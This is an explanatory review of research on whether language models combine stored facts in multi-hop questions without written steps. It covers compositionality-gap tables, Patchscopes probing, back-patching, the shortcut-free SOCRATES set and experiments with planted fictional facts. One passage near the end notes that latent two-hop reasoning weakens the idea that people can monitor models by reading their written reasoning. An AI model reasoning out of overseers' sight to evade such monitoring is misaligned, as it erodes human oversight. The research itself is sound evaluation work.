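### How much of this applies to a sub-question dialogue

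A sub-question dialogue plans the steps for the model and asks a complete question in every turn, whereas a sharded dialogue withholds information and leaves the planning to the model. A model asked "Who is the performer of Imagine?" doesn't have to guess missing details or revise its answer when the next sub-question arrives. Two of the main reasons models fail in sharded dialogues are therefore largely absent.

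Laban and colleagues tested something similar with a seventh task, translating a ten-sentence document from German to English. The user sent two sentences at a time and asked for a translation of everything so far. Scores didn't fall. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 with FULL and 42.1 with SHARDED, and GPT-4o went up from 35.9 to 40.9. The researchers explain that a model can translate each new piece largely without the others. Sub-questions with the bridge entity filled in can also be answered largely without one another, so neither the 39% drop nor the 17% drop is a good estimate of how much a sub-question dialogue lowers performance.

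The dialogue format may still reduce accuracy. *KnowMT-Bench* asks each of its 801 questions about medicine, finance and law twice, once alone and once as the last of two to five related questions. The question is worded the same way both times and can be understood without the earlier ones. Even so, most models answered less accurately and made more false statements after answering the related questions. The researchers attribute this mainly to misinformation in the models' own earlier answers. Those answers were paragraph-length, which leaves much more room for errors than a reply like "John Lennon", so the effect is probably smaller in a short factual dialogue, though none of these experiments measures it there directly.

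#### Controls worth borrowing

The most useful control to borrow is CONCAT. A tester can send all the sub-questions in one message and compare the answers with those from the dialogue. If the instructions and examples are the same, any difference comes from the turns. The single message has to leave the placeholders empty, as in "Who is the spouse of [answer 1]?", because writing "John Lennon" there would give away the answer to the first sub-question. In the dialogue, the model's own answers should fill the placeholders, because supplying the correct ones would add information that the single message lacks.

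In the sharded design, comparing FULL with CONCAT measures the effect of rewording, because the clues add nothing to the question. But a list of sub-questions also provides a plan, so comparing it with the original question would mix the benefit of the plan with any harm from the new wording. To check the wording separately, the tester can ask each sub-question in two or three ways.

When a model answers every sub-question correctly but still gives the wrong final answer, an adapted RECAP can help identify the cause. The tester repeats the sub-questions with the model's own answers and then asks the original question, as in the last call of Incremental prompting. If the model now succeeds, it had the facts and could combine them, and probably lost track of them during the dialogue. It may also succeed just because it got another attempt, so the tester should compare the result with asking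 the original question again at the same point without repeating the sub-questions and answers.

Repeated runs are also worth copying, but not the practice of counting the best of several attempts, which would hide errors in a test of knowledge. The tester should score one answer per sub-question and report how much the results vary between runs. The wording should also stay fixed. Handa and Azad's simulated user rephrased the clues each time and expressed one of them in 11 different ways over 15 conversations. Rephrasing makes the conversations more natural, but a sub-question dialogue doesn't need to sound natural, and the changes in wording add another source of variation.

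Finally, a sharded dialogue can serve as a control because it has a similar number of turns and the same information, but no plan. If a model fails the original question, succeeds with the sub-questions and fails again in the sharded dialogue, extra turns or chances to answer can't explain the success. The plan more likely explains it, so the original failure was probably a decomposition failure.

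## Sorting failures by their sub-questions: GPT-J and Llama 3 on MQuAKE

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues asked each sub-question separately, without a dialogue, and sorted the multi-hop questions by the results. They tested two small models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B, on questions of two to four hops from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Researchers use this set to check whether changing one fact in a model also changes the answers that depend on it. For example, if the model is changed to name a new British prime minister, it should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Liu and colleagues used the questions to test facts the models had learned in training, without changing any.

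A question counted as Correct if the model answered it and all its sub-questions correctly, Incorrect if the model answered all the sub-questions correctly but failed the whole question, and Missing if it failed the whole question and at least one sub-question. Incorrect questions are therefore decomposition failures, and Missing questions are knowledge gaps. The table gives the number of questions in each category and the compositionality gap calculated from these counts.

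| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J: Correct | 233 | 133 | 42 | 408 |
| GPT-J: Incorrect | 298 | 366 | 178 | 842 |
| GPT-J: Missing | 562 | 605 | 460 | 1,627 |
| **GPT-J: gap** | **56.1%** | **73.3%** | **80.9%** | **67.4%** |
| Llama 3 8B: Correct | 609 | 330 | 275 | 1,214 |
| Llama 3 8B: Incorrect | 420 | 477 | 397 | 1,294 |
| Llama 3 8B: Missing | 301 | 451 | 168 | 920 |
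| **Llama 3 8B: gap** | **40.8%** | **59.1%** | **59.1%** | **51.6%** |

Llama 3 answered every sub-question correctly for 2,508 multi-hop questions but still got 1,294 of those multi-hop questions wrong. GPT-J answered every sub-question correctly for 1,250 and got 842 of those wrong. Llama 3 therefore had more of the facts and was better at combining them, yet decomposition failures made up a larger share of its errors (58%, against 34% for GPT-J). As a model learns more facts, a larger share of its remaining errors are ones that more facts would not fix.

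Other models of this size do about as well. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 213 chains from MQuAKE. Without written steps, they answered 51–54% of them correctly.

The gap grows with the number of hops, but more slowly than we might expect. A two-hop question requires the model to link facts once, a three-hop question twice and a four-hop question three times. If each model made every link as reliably as it does in two-hop questions, and independently of the others, Llama 3's gap would be 65% at three hops and 79% at four, and GPT-J's would be 81% and 92%. All four measured gaps are smaller, Llama 3's four-hop gap by 20 points.

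One reason may be that the four-hop questions use better-known facts. Only 20% of Llama 3's four-hop questions are Missing, compared with 36% of its three-hop questions, even though a four-hop question has one more fact to get wrong. The models may also skip part of a long chain.

Liu and colleagues count a fact as known after one correct answer. As noted earlier, this overstates decomposition failure, but probably not by enough to explain most of the gap. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that small models trained from scratch can also answer 97% of single-fact questions correctly and almost no two-hop ones.

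### The questions outside the three groups

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a case where the model answers the whole question correctly but gets a sub-question wrong. Their sorting leaves out these cases, and they don't report how often they occurred.

The totals of the three groups suggest that shortcuts, where a model answers correctly with a part missing, may have been common. The groups add up to 3,428 questions for Llama 3 but only 2,877 for GPT-J. If both models received the same questions, at least 551 of GPT-J's fell outside the groups. If all 551 were shortcuts, GPT-J would have answered more questions correctly with a part missing than with every part in place (408). Some may have fallen outside the groups for other reasons.

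Leaving these questions out doesn't change the gap, which is calculated only from questions where the model answered every sub-question correctly. But it means the table can't show either model's accuracy on whole questions. If shortcuts are common, some of the Correct answers probably come from them too, and the table then understates how often the models fail to combine facts.

### The gap in newer models

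Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in larger and more recent models, using 18 two-step tasks. Some are factual, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year. The non-factual tasks include adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. The prompt shows ten inputs with their final outputs, such as book titles with the author's birth year, and the model has to give the output for an eleventh input without being told the task.

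Llama 3 3B failed 20–100% of the compositions whose steps it could do separately, depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, using 100 examples per task.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
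| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the gap didn't shrink at all between Llama 3 70B and the 405B version trained to follow instructions. The reasoning models could write out intermediate steps, using up to 2,000 tokens. This helped o4-mini far more than DeepSeek-R1, though Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that OpenAI's models may also have used external tools. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

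Part of the gap may arise because the models have to infer the task from examples. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Some of the failures in the table therefore probably occurred because the model didn't recognise what the examples had in common. A question like "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" avoids this problem because it names both relations.

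### What "Missing" proves

A Missing question shows that the model failed to produce a fact when Liu and colleagues asked for it. There is good evidence that GPT-J had stored many of these facts. *MQuAKE* kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall every fact in it after seeing eight examples in the prompt. GPT-J should therefore have been able to produce all the facts in these questions, yet in Liu and colleagues' test it failed at least one sub-question in 1,627 of them. The model was the same, so the difference must lie in the prompts or the scoring.

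This filter also makes the set a poor guide to how often models lack facts in general, because it removed the chains with facts that GPT-J couldn't recall.

Calderon and colleagues' test of Wikipedia facts, described earlier, shows which stored facts a model is likely to miss. The model gave eight responses to each prompt and passed if more than half of the gradable responses were correct.

Rare facts were harder to recall even when the model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the rare ones. A chain through an obscure musician is therefore more likely to be classified as Missing, even if the model has stored every fact in it.

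GPT-5 also recalled fewer of the stored facts when the question reversed the order of the original text (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models could often select an answer that they couldn't produce.

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between questions close to the source text and more natural ones, and found that rewording had no significant effect. A model may still produce a particular fact under one wording and not another, but paraphrasing alone probably won't turn many Missing questions into known ones. A tester who suspects that a fact is stored would do better to supply related context, offer multiple-choice answers or let the model generate reasoning before it answers.

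Asking the same question repeatedly isn't enough either. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question from three models, with reasoning on and off, and counted a question as answered if any attempt was correct. Even with 100 attempts, the models answered more questions with reasoning on, in some cases nearly twice as many.

Training can also make facts easier to recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on the multi-hop set HotpotQA. It hadn't trained on either set, so it had probably already stored most of the newly recalled facts.

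Even with these results, some missing facts may not be stored at all. In Calderon and colleagues' tests of the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Llama 3 8B falls between those two in size, so many of its Missing questions may involve facts it never learned.

Allowing the model to think before answering can also shift questions between groups. Suppose it may think about the sub-questions but must answer the whole question immediately. A fact that it can recall only by thinking then counts as known, and the question moves from Missing to Incorrect. The tester would record a decomposition failure, although the model may just have been unable to recall one fact without thinking. Allowing thinking for both the sub-questions and the whole question, or for neither, avoids this.

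### Reading the bridge entity inside the model

The Incorrect questions raise a different problem, since the model can produce each fact on request but not use them together. Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity inside six models with a method called Patchscopes, which turns an internal state into text:

1. Run a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and record the internal state at one word and one layer.
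2. Insert that state into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends in a placeholder.
3. Let the model continue the text. If it writes "John Lennon", the state contained enough information to identify him.

The researchers applied this at two places: the end of "Imagine", where the first hop is complete, and the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear. They also looked for signs of information passing from the first place to the second, partly by blocking that route for seven layers at a time and checking whether the output changed.

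The table gives the average layers for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The wrong answers come from questions for which the model could recall both facts.

| Llama 3 8B | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity first readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information first passes to the end of the prompt | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Final answer first readable at the end of the prompt | 13.5 | 17.2 |

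When the model answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable before information passed to the end of the prompt. When it failed, the order was reversed, as if the information had passed before the model identified Lennon. The comparison isn't exact, because for wrong answers the researchers counted any change in the output as a sign that important information had passed.

The pattern is also less clear in other models. The same reversal appeared in LLaMA 2 7B and Llama 3 70B but not in the remaining three. In two of the six models, the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier in failures than in successes. Llama 3 8B had the largest delay, at three layers.

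Across the six models, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the first hop in 41–78% of failures, so the models had often completed the first hop and still got the answer wrong.

### Back-patching

The repair that Biran and colleagues tried for a bridge entity that arrives too late, mentioned earlier, is called back-patching. It has five steps:

1. Choose a two-hop question that the model fails although it answers both sub-questions correctly.
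2. Run the question and record the internal state at one word after a later layer, such as layer 20.
3. Run the same question again, but at an earlier layer, such as layer 8, replace the state at that word with the recorded one.
4. Let the computation continue, so that the layers in between process the information a second time.
5. Try other pairs of layers, and count the question as repaired if any pair produces the right answer.

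This procedure only gives the model more layers in which to use what it has already computed. It does not supply the identity of the bridge entity.

| Model | Questions failed | Repaired at the end of the first hop | Repaired at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
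| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

The "up to 66%" in the paper's abstract is the result for Pythia 6.9B. The four LLaMA models did slightly better with back-patching at the end of the prompt, which suggests that they failed more often at the second hop.

A model with 32 layers has 496 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, so some repairs could be accidental, particularly if the correct answer is a common name. Inserting states from unrelated questions the same number of times would show how many repairs to expect by chance.

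Back-patching also left 100% of the originally correct answers correct, but under the same rule, which requires only that at least one pair of layers work for each question. This doesn't show that any fixed pair would repair failures without breaking correct answers. Biran and colleagues don't recommend back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

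### Answers that become readable before the bridge

Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to their Correct questions and found that the final answer sometimes becomes readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which they call layer-order inversion. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. Its last two rows cover only the questions for which both the first bridge entity and the answer were readable.

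| Llama 3 8B | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bridge entity readable, average layer | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Final answer readable, average layer | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Questions where the answer came first | 37% | 46% | 70% |
| Questions measured | 258 | 185 | 116 |

The answer came first in more than a third of the individual two-hop questions. The paper says that two-hop questions show no inversion, but this is true only of the averages.

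The four-hop average is less reliable than the 70% might suggest. In Patchscopes, early layers can produce almost random text, which may match the answer by accident if the answer is a common name such as a country. When the researchers kept only the outputs most similar to the question, the answer's lead over the bridge entity fell from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the filter. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions still appeared later on average than the first bridge entity (layer 9.5 against 5.4), but the model's Correct group had only 42 such questions.

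An answer that is readable early may also have no effect on what the model finally writes. To test this, Liu and colleagues disrupted the internal states at individual words and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers lowered that probability more at the last few words than at the question's starting entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. The same disruption at the last few words had much less effect in Llama 3. Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion, therefore seems to rely less on the answers that are readable early.

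Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers bring up many facts associated with the question, including some from later hops, and deeper layers pick out the answer. A question about the spouse of a song's performer might bring up Yoko Ono before the model has identified John Lennon. On Incorrect questions, the early layers brought up less of the later facts, and the deeper layers often failed to make the final answer stand out from the bridge entities. On Missing questions, even the first bridge entity was much harder to read than in the other two groups. That supports the distinction between Missing and Incorrect, but an entity may be unreadable either because the model never learned the fact or because it couldn't recall it.

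### Where the two accounts conflict

Biran and colleagues hold that a model needs the bridge entity before it can find the answer, while Liu and colleagues hold that the hops have no fixed order.

Liu and colleagues argue that back-patching works by strengthening the early recall of later facts. Giving the second hop more time would produce the same repairs, so back-patching doesn't settle the question.

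Experiments that insert the bridge entity directly provide a better test. Shi gave models two-hop questions and, at the words describing the bridge entity, inserted the internal state each model produces when it reads the entity's name. This raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% they reached when the question named the entity. The insertion helped only in the early-to-middle layers (2–10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B) and failed in late layers, as the account in *Hopping Too Late* predicts.

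Shi also inserted the state for a different entity, which is like replacing Lennon with another musician and checking whether the model names that musician's spouse. Three models gave the answer that matched the inserted entity 57–68% of the time, but answered ordinary two-hop questions in the same format correctly only 43–51% of the time. The second hop therefore uses the bridge entity, and it works better with a clear version of that entity than with the one the model produces itself. So timing may not be the only problem. Zhang and colleagues' explanation also stresses whether a model represents an entity the same way in different contexts.

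For two-hop questions, this evidence favours Biran and colleagues, but it is less clear for longer chains. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on chains of up to four hops handle earlier hops in earlier layers. Llama 3, however, was trained on ordinary text and may have learned more associations that let it skip a step.

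Both accounts may be right about different questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside Llama 3 3B for the intermediate answer in cases where it solved both the individual steps and the whole task. When the model found a word's antonym and translated it into Spanish, the antonym was clearly readable before the translation. When it went from a film to its director's birth year, the director was almost never readable, even though the year was correct. Accuracy had little to do with which route the model took. The intermediate answer was often readable even when the model failed, so finding "John Lennon" inside a model does not show that it will name Yoko Ono.

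## Ruling out memorised answers: the SOCRATES questions

A model that can recall both facts can still reach the right answer by a shortcut. More sub-questions wouldn't reveal the shortcut, because the model would answer them correctly too.

Yang and colleagues tried to solve this by choosing questions for which a model is unlikely to have a shortcut. They named the set SOCRATES, from "shortcut-free latent reasoning".

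### Two ways to skip the chain

The main example is an unfinished sentence that the model has to complete with the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is her birth year, 1984. The 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States.

In a subject-object shortcut, the model links the first entity directly to the answer. Johansson is American, so many documents mention both her and the United States. A model could complete the sentence correctly from that association, even though her nationality is irrelevant to the question.

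With a relation-object shortcut, the model ignores Johansson and answers from the wording of the relation. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is a good guess for any year. That guess would be right for four of the 30 Games held up to 2024, or 13%, which is more than twice the best models' score on SOCRATES questions with a year as the bridge.

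Both shortcuts also exist for single facts. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, asked whether a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" picks the place that appears most often with Obama's name in its training text. In their example that place is Chicago, which is wrong. They estimated the effect of these statistics on 32 models, without retraining them, and found that the models relied on both shortcuts. They also found a third, repeating a sentence from the training text. In a two-hop question, such a sentence would normally contain the first entity and the answer, so removing questions where these two appear together also deals with this shortcut.

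Shortcuts make the compositionality gap look too small. In the earlier invented example, Model A had 40 successes and 20 decomposition failures, a gap of 33%. Suppose 15 of the successes came from shortcuts. Leaving those questions out would raise the gap to 44% (20 of 45). If the model would have failed all 15 without the shortcut, the gap would be 58% (35 of 60).

### How Yang and colleagues chose the questions

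They started with pairs of facts from Wikidata that share a bridge entity, and avoided facts that change often, since the models had learned from text of different dates. They then removed questions in several ways:

1. They searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document.
2. They made a further check by web search, which reaches pages outside those documents.
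3. They removed cases in which a partial match could help, for instance because a name gives away part of the chain.
4. They tested for guessing.

The Johansson question illustrates the problem but would not survive the first step.

One can test for guessing by removing part of the question and checking whether the model still answers correctly. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), which extends the questions from *Hopping Too Late* to more languages, uses two shortened versions. Its example is about Stephen Harper, a former prime minister of Canada.

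| Version | Question | What the answer "Ottawa" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? | Composition or a shortcut |
| Without the first entity | What is the capital of the country of citizenship of? | A guess from the relations |
| Without the first relation | What is the capital of Stephen Harper? | A direct link from Harper to Ottawa |

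These tests discard questions whose answers a model can guess, even if it might also be able to work them out. For measuring composition, it is probably better to discard too many questions than too few, since a few lucky guesses can make up most of a low score.

The final set has 7,232 cases of 17 types. Yang and colleagues also found that 85% of the questions in an earlier data set were open to shortcuts. Models didn't necessarily use a shortcut in 85% of their correct answers, but a tester who uses an unscreened set can't tell which correct answers involved combining facts.

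### Latent and chain-of-thought composability

Yang and colleagues score a model only on questions for which it knows both single facts. Latent composability is the share of these questions that the model answers correctly without written steps, and chain-of-thought composability is the share it answers correctly with them. If a model knows both facts for 200 questions and answers 20 correctly without written steps and 180 with them, it scores 10% on the first measure and 90% on the second. Because the model knows both facts for every question counted, a difference between the two scores is hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

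The researchers tested 41 models, none newer than early 2025. When the bridge entity was a country, the best models reached a latent composability of just over 80%. When it was a year, the best reached only 5–6%. When the models wrote out their steps, the results were much higher for years and varied far less between types of bridge entity.

Country and year questions have the same form, and both name their two relations in order, so they should be about equally easy to plan. If bad planning were the main cause of the failures, the scores for the two types should be similar. The difference of about 75 points therefore suggests that the main cause is composition, the step in which the model has to use an unwritten bridge entity to find the second fact.

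It also means that the results of a sub-question dialogue can depend heavily on the questions. For a strong model of that period, sub-questions would correct the answers to most year questions it has the facts for, but could correct at most about a fifth of the answers to country questions. A tester comparing two question sets might conclude that one reveals much more decomposition failure, when it only has more questions with a year as the intermediate answer.

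#### Larger models and better-informed models

Yang and colleagues report that larger models tended to have higher latent composability, but the gain from size depended on the type of bridge. The gain can't have been large when the bridge was a year, since even the best model reached only 6%. The researchers also saw latent composition emerge during a model's training.

Latent composability also rose roughly in line with the number of single facts a model knew, again at a different rate for each type of bridge. This is a little surprising, because the score already leaves out questions that depend on facts the model doesn't know. A model that knows more is also scored on more questions, probably including some about obscure people, which should make the test harder.

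One explanation is that more training improves both recall and composition. Another is that a better-informed model recalls its facts more reliably. Yu and colleagues criticise SOCRATES on this point for lacking the paraphrase check they used on their own questions. That check lowered their failure rates by less than 10 points. A correction of that size might change the ranking of two similar models, but it couldn't explain the difference between countries and years.

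### Why a year is harder than a country

Yang and colleagues looked inside the models and found that the bridge entity formed more often in question types with higher latent composability. So in many year questions, the model may never arrive at "1984" internally, even though it can state Johansson's birth year when asked.

This agrees less well with the weak relationship that Khandelwal and Pavlick found between a readable bridge entity and accuracy (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect fit). However, they did not design their tasks to exclude shortcuts, and a model that uses a shortcut doesn't need the bridge entity. This could explain at least some of the disagreement.

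Khandelwal and Pavlick's results also suggest another way a model could skip the intermediate step. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, which we can picture as a position in space. For some tasks, the same shift in this space leads approximately from any input to its final answer. The better such a shift worked for a task, the less often Khandelwal and Pavlick could read the bridge entity inside the model (r² = 0.65). So a model might get from a person to a capital city through a general regularity, for example because people and places from the same country lie in similar directions, even if it never saw that person and that city together in training. Searching for documents that mention both would not detect this. Such a regularity seems much less likely to connect an actress with the host of the Olympics in her birth year.

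If this explained the high score for countries, however, we would expect the bridge entity to be missing inside the model. Yang and colleagues found it more often for countries than for the low-scoring types. Real composition therefore seems the better explanation for much of the 80%, though perhaps not all of it.

Training data may matter more. People often write phrases such as "the capital of her home country", where an unnamed country links two facts, but rarely phrases such as "the winner of the prize in the year of her birth", where the link is a year. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, a small network could use a fact as the second hop only if that fact had already served as one in training. Facts about countries have probably served as second hops in training data far more often than facts about years.

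Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of such exposure, but Karmim and colleagues did on a small scale. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy. For only some people, the training text also included two-hop statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The GPT-2 models reached 76% accuracy for these people on two-hop questions left out of the later fine-tuning. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1–2% under all nine ways of writing the extra text.

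Exposure made a difference, but perhaps not by teaching the models to compose. Statements that named the bridge person had no effect on their own, while statements that left that person out raised accuracy to 54–71%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts. Such associations are close to the subject-object shortcut that SOCRATES tries to exclude. The experiment can't show that a model exposed to many facts about countries will combine them correctly for a person it has never seen in such a statement.

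How a model stores facts about years may add to the difficulty. Writers usually say "the 1984 Summer Olympics", so the fact about the host may be attached to that whole name rather than to "1984". The model would then have to join the year to the event before it could look up the host. It wouldn't need this step to look up a country's capital or currency. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test by comparing events that usually have the year in their name with events that don't.

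*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that newer models answer more two-hop questions without written steps, but that the type of fact still matters.

### A set made up almost entirely of years

The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 cases (96%), a country in 166 (2%), and something else in the remaining 91.

The removal of shared documents is probably the main reason. A person and the capital of that person's country are likely to appear together somewhere in 4.8 billion documents. An actress and the winner of a prize in her birth year are much less likely to appear together, because usually only the year connects them. Questions with a country in the middle are not rare in themselves, as *Bridge Routing Heads* counts 18,893 instances with a country as the bridge.

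You can therefore learn almost nothing about country questions from an average over the whole set, and the scores for each type of bridge are much more informative. Leaving aside the other 91 cases, a model that knew every fact and scored 80% on country questions and 6% on year questions would score about 8% overall. The same model would score 43% if the two types were equally common, and 78% if their question counts were swapped.

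The country scores are less precise than the year scores. Even if a model knew the facts for all 166 country questions, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. For a score of 6% on all the year questions, the margin would be about half a point. The margins are wider for a model that knows fewer of the facts, so small differences between models on country questions may be due to chance. The difference between country and year scores is very unlikely to be.

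SOCRATES also has no questions longer than two hops. Yang and colleagues explain that latent composability is already so low at two hops that longer chains might leave no successes to study.

### What a search of 4.8 billion documents can miss

Most developers don't publish their training data, so the documents that Yang and colleagues searched are a proxy for it. The actual training data may include books, private collections or newer pages that those documents lack. A search by name can also miss a nickname or a different spelling. The web search reduces these risks but doesn't cover private data.

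The proxy can also drop questions needlessly, because two names on the same long page may be unrelated, and a model may never have read that page. Dropping these questions is cautious, but it leaves fewer famous people in the set because their names appear alongside so many others. The scores may therefore not apply to questions about them.

Developers might also have trained their models on artificial text generated from a database like Wikidata, and such text could state the two-hop facts outright. Yang and colleagues consider this very unlikely for the models they tested, because those models had low latent composability and high chain-of-thought composability. Models that had memorised the final answers should have been able to give them without writing out the steps.

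That is a good argument for the year questions, where a score of 5% leaves little room for memorised answers. It doesn't work for the country questions, because the best models answered about 80% of them at once, and many of those answers could be memorised. The guess tests and the bridge entities found inside the models make it likely that much of this success is real, but they can't rule out every association learned from training text the tester hasn't seen. A tester can rule these out by teaching the model invented facts that no earlier document contains, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) does.

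## Facts planted by the experimenter: when models fail to combine what they know

A tester who invents facts and teaches them to a model knows exactly what the model has seen about them. No older document can supply a shortcut to the answer, and the tester can confirm that the model has learned each fact by asking about it separately. A two-hop question that names both relations also takes very little planning. If the model still gets it wrong, it most likely failed to combine the facts.

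In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans added invented facts to models that were already trained. Karmim et al. and Zhang et al. instead trained small networks from scratch. All three teams produced models that could state both facts but not combine them, though they disagree about what a model needs in order to combine them.

### Fictional couples and their birthplaces

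Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains about characters from an imaginary saga called "Spouses". Each chain links a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. Russ, for example, is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

The researchers split the chains into a "demonstrated" and an "undemonstrated" group:

| | Single facts | Two-hop questions with written steps | Two-hop questions answered directly |
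|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated chains | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 undemonstrated chains | Training | Test | Test |

The demonstrated chains give the model practice at combining facts, and the undemonstrated ones test whether it can combine facts it has seen only separately. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 questions and answers. The researchers used it to fine-tune (further train) Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

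All four models recalled the single facts. On the undemonstrated chains, they did well when they could write out the steps but no better than chance when they had to answer directly. Accuracy can hide partial progress, such as ranking the right city second, so the researchers also measured how much probability the two open models gave to the right answer. It was about the same as for answers shuffled at random among the questions, so even the probabilities showed no partial progress towards the right city.

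This is a compositionality gap of nearly 100%. If the tester asked about Russ and Hay one sub-question at a time, the model would probably succeed, and the tester would record a decomposition failure for almost every chain.

Biran and colleagues' explanation for failures on real facts, that the model identifies the bridge entity too late, is not enough to explain this failure. A model passes through its layers once, so it has to identify Russ's spouse before it reaches the layers that hold Hay's birthplace. If order were the only problem, accuracy should be around 50%, because chance alone would put about half the pairs in the right order. Llama 3 also failed to combine the facts when training forced the right order, with the spouse facts in roughly the first dozen layers and the birthplace facts in the next dozen. An extra training signal that encouraged layer 10 to represent the spouse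 didn't help either, because the model learned to do this only for the chains it was trained on.

Direct answers did improve when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. Adding sentences about the same couple to the document, such as their heights and hobbies, made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten brought it back to chance, although the correct answers were still slightly more probable than shuffled ones.

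This improvement may not involve composition. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ, Hay and Showing appear in one document, the model can learn to connect Russ with Showing directly. This subject-object shortcut supports Yang and colleagues' decision to drop every SOCRATES question whose first entity and answer appear in the same document.

The model could also answer directly when the researchers put the facts in the prompt, along with ten irrelevant chains, instead of training the model on them. Guessing among the eleven cities would be right 9% of the time. In this setting the model doesn't have to recall anything, because both facts are in the prompt.

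### One invented fact and one real one

The researchers changed their conclusion after testing chains that combined an invented fact with a real one. They made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, each fact linking a fictional person to a real thing, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone and then asked, for instance, who created Nadia's favourite language. The model had to supply the second fact, who created Scala, from its original training.

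The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written steps, it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, or about three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts.

A model could answer some of these questions correctly without using the person's name, such as by guessing a common type of programming language every time. A model that did this would give the right answers no more probability than the same answers shuffled among the questions. The right answers were clearly more probable, so the model must have used the invented fact.

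The 2024 version of the paper was titled "The two-hop curse", and the failures it reported looked like a basic limit of language models. If models couldn't combine two separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning, they would probably have to write out complicated plans too, and people could monitor them by reading that reasoning. But Llama 3 8B did combine separately learned facts in the half-invented chains, which rules out such a strong claim. The revised paper drops the name and warns that an artificial set-up can produce false failures, just as a shortcut can produce false successes.

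Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference, but they offer a guess about the failures. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce Hay as an answer. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to start from Hay. Training doesn't require the model to represent Hay the same way in both roles, so the representation it produces from the first fact may be useless for recalling the second. Writing "Hay" down solves this, because the model then reads the name as it would in any question.

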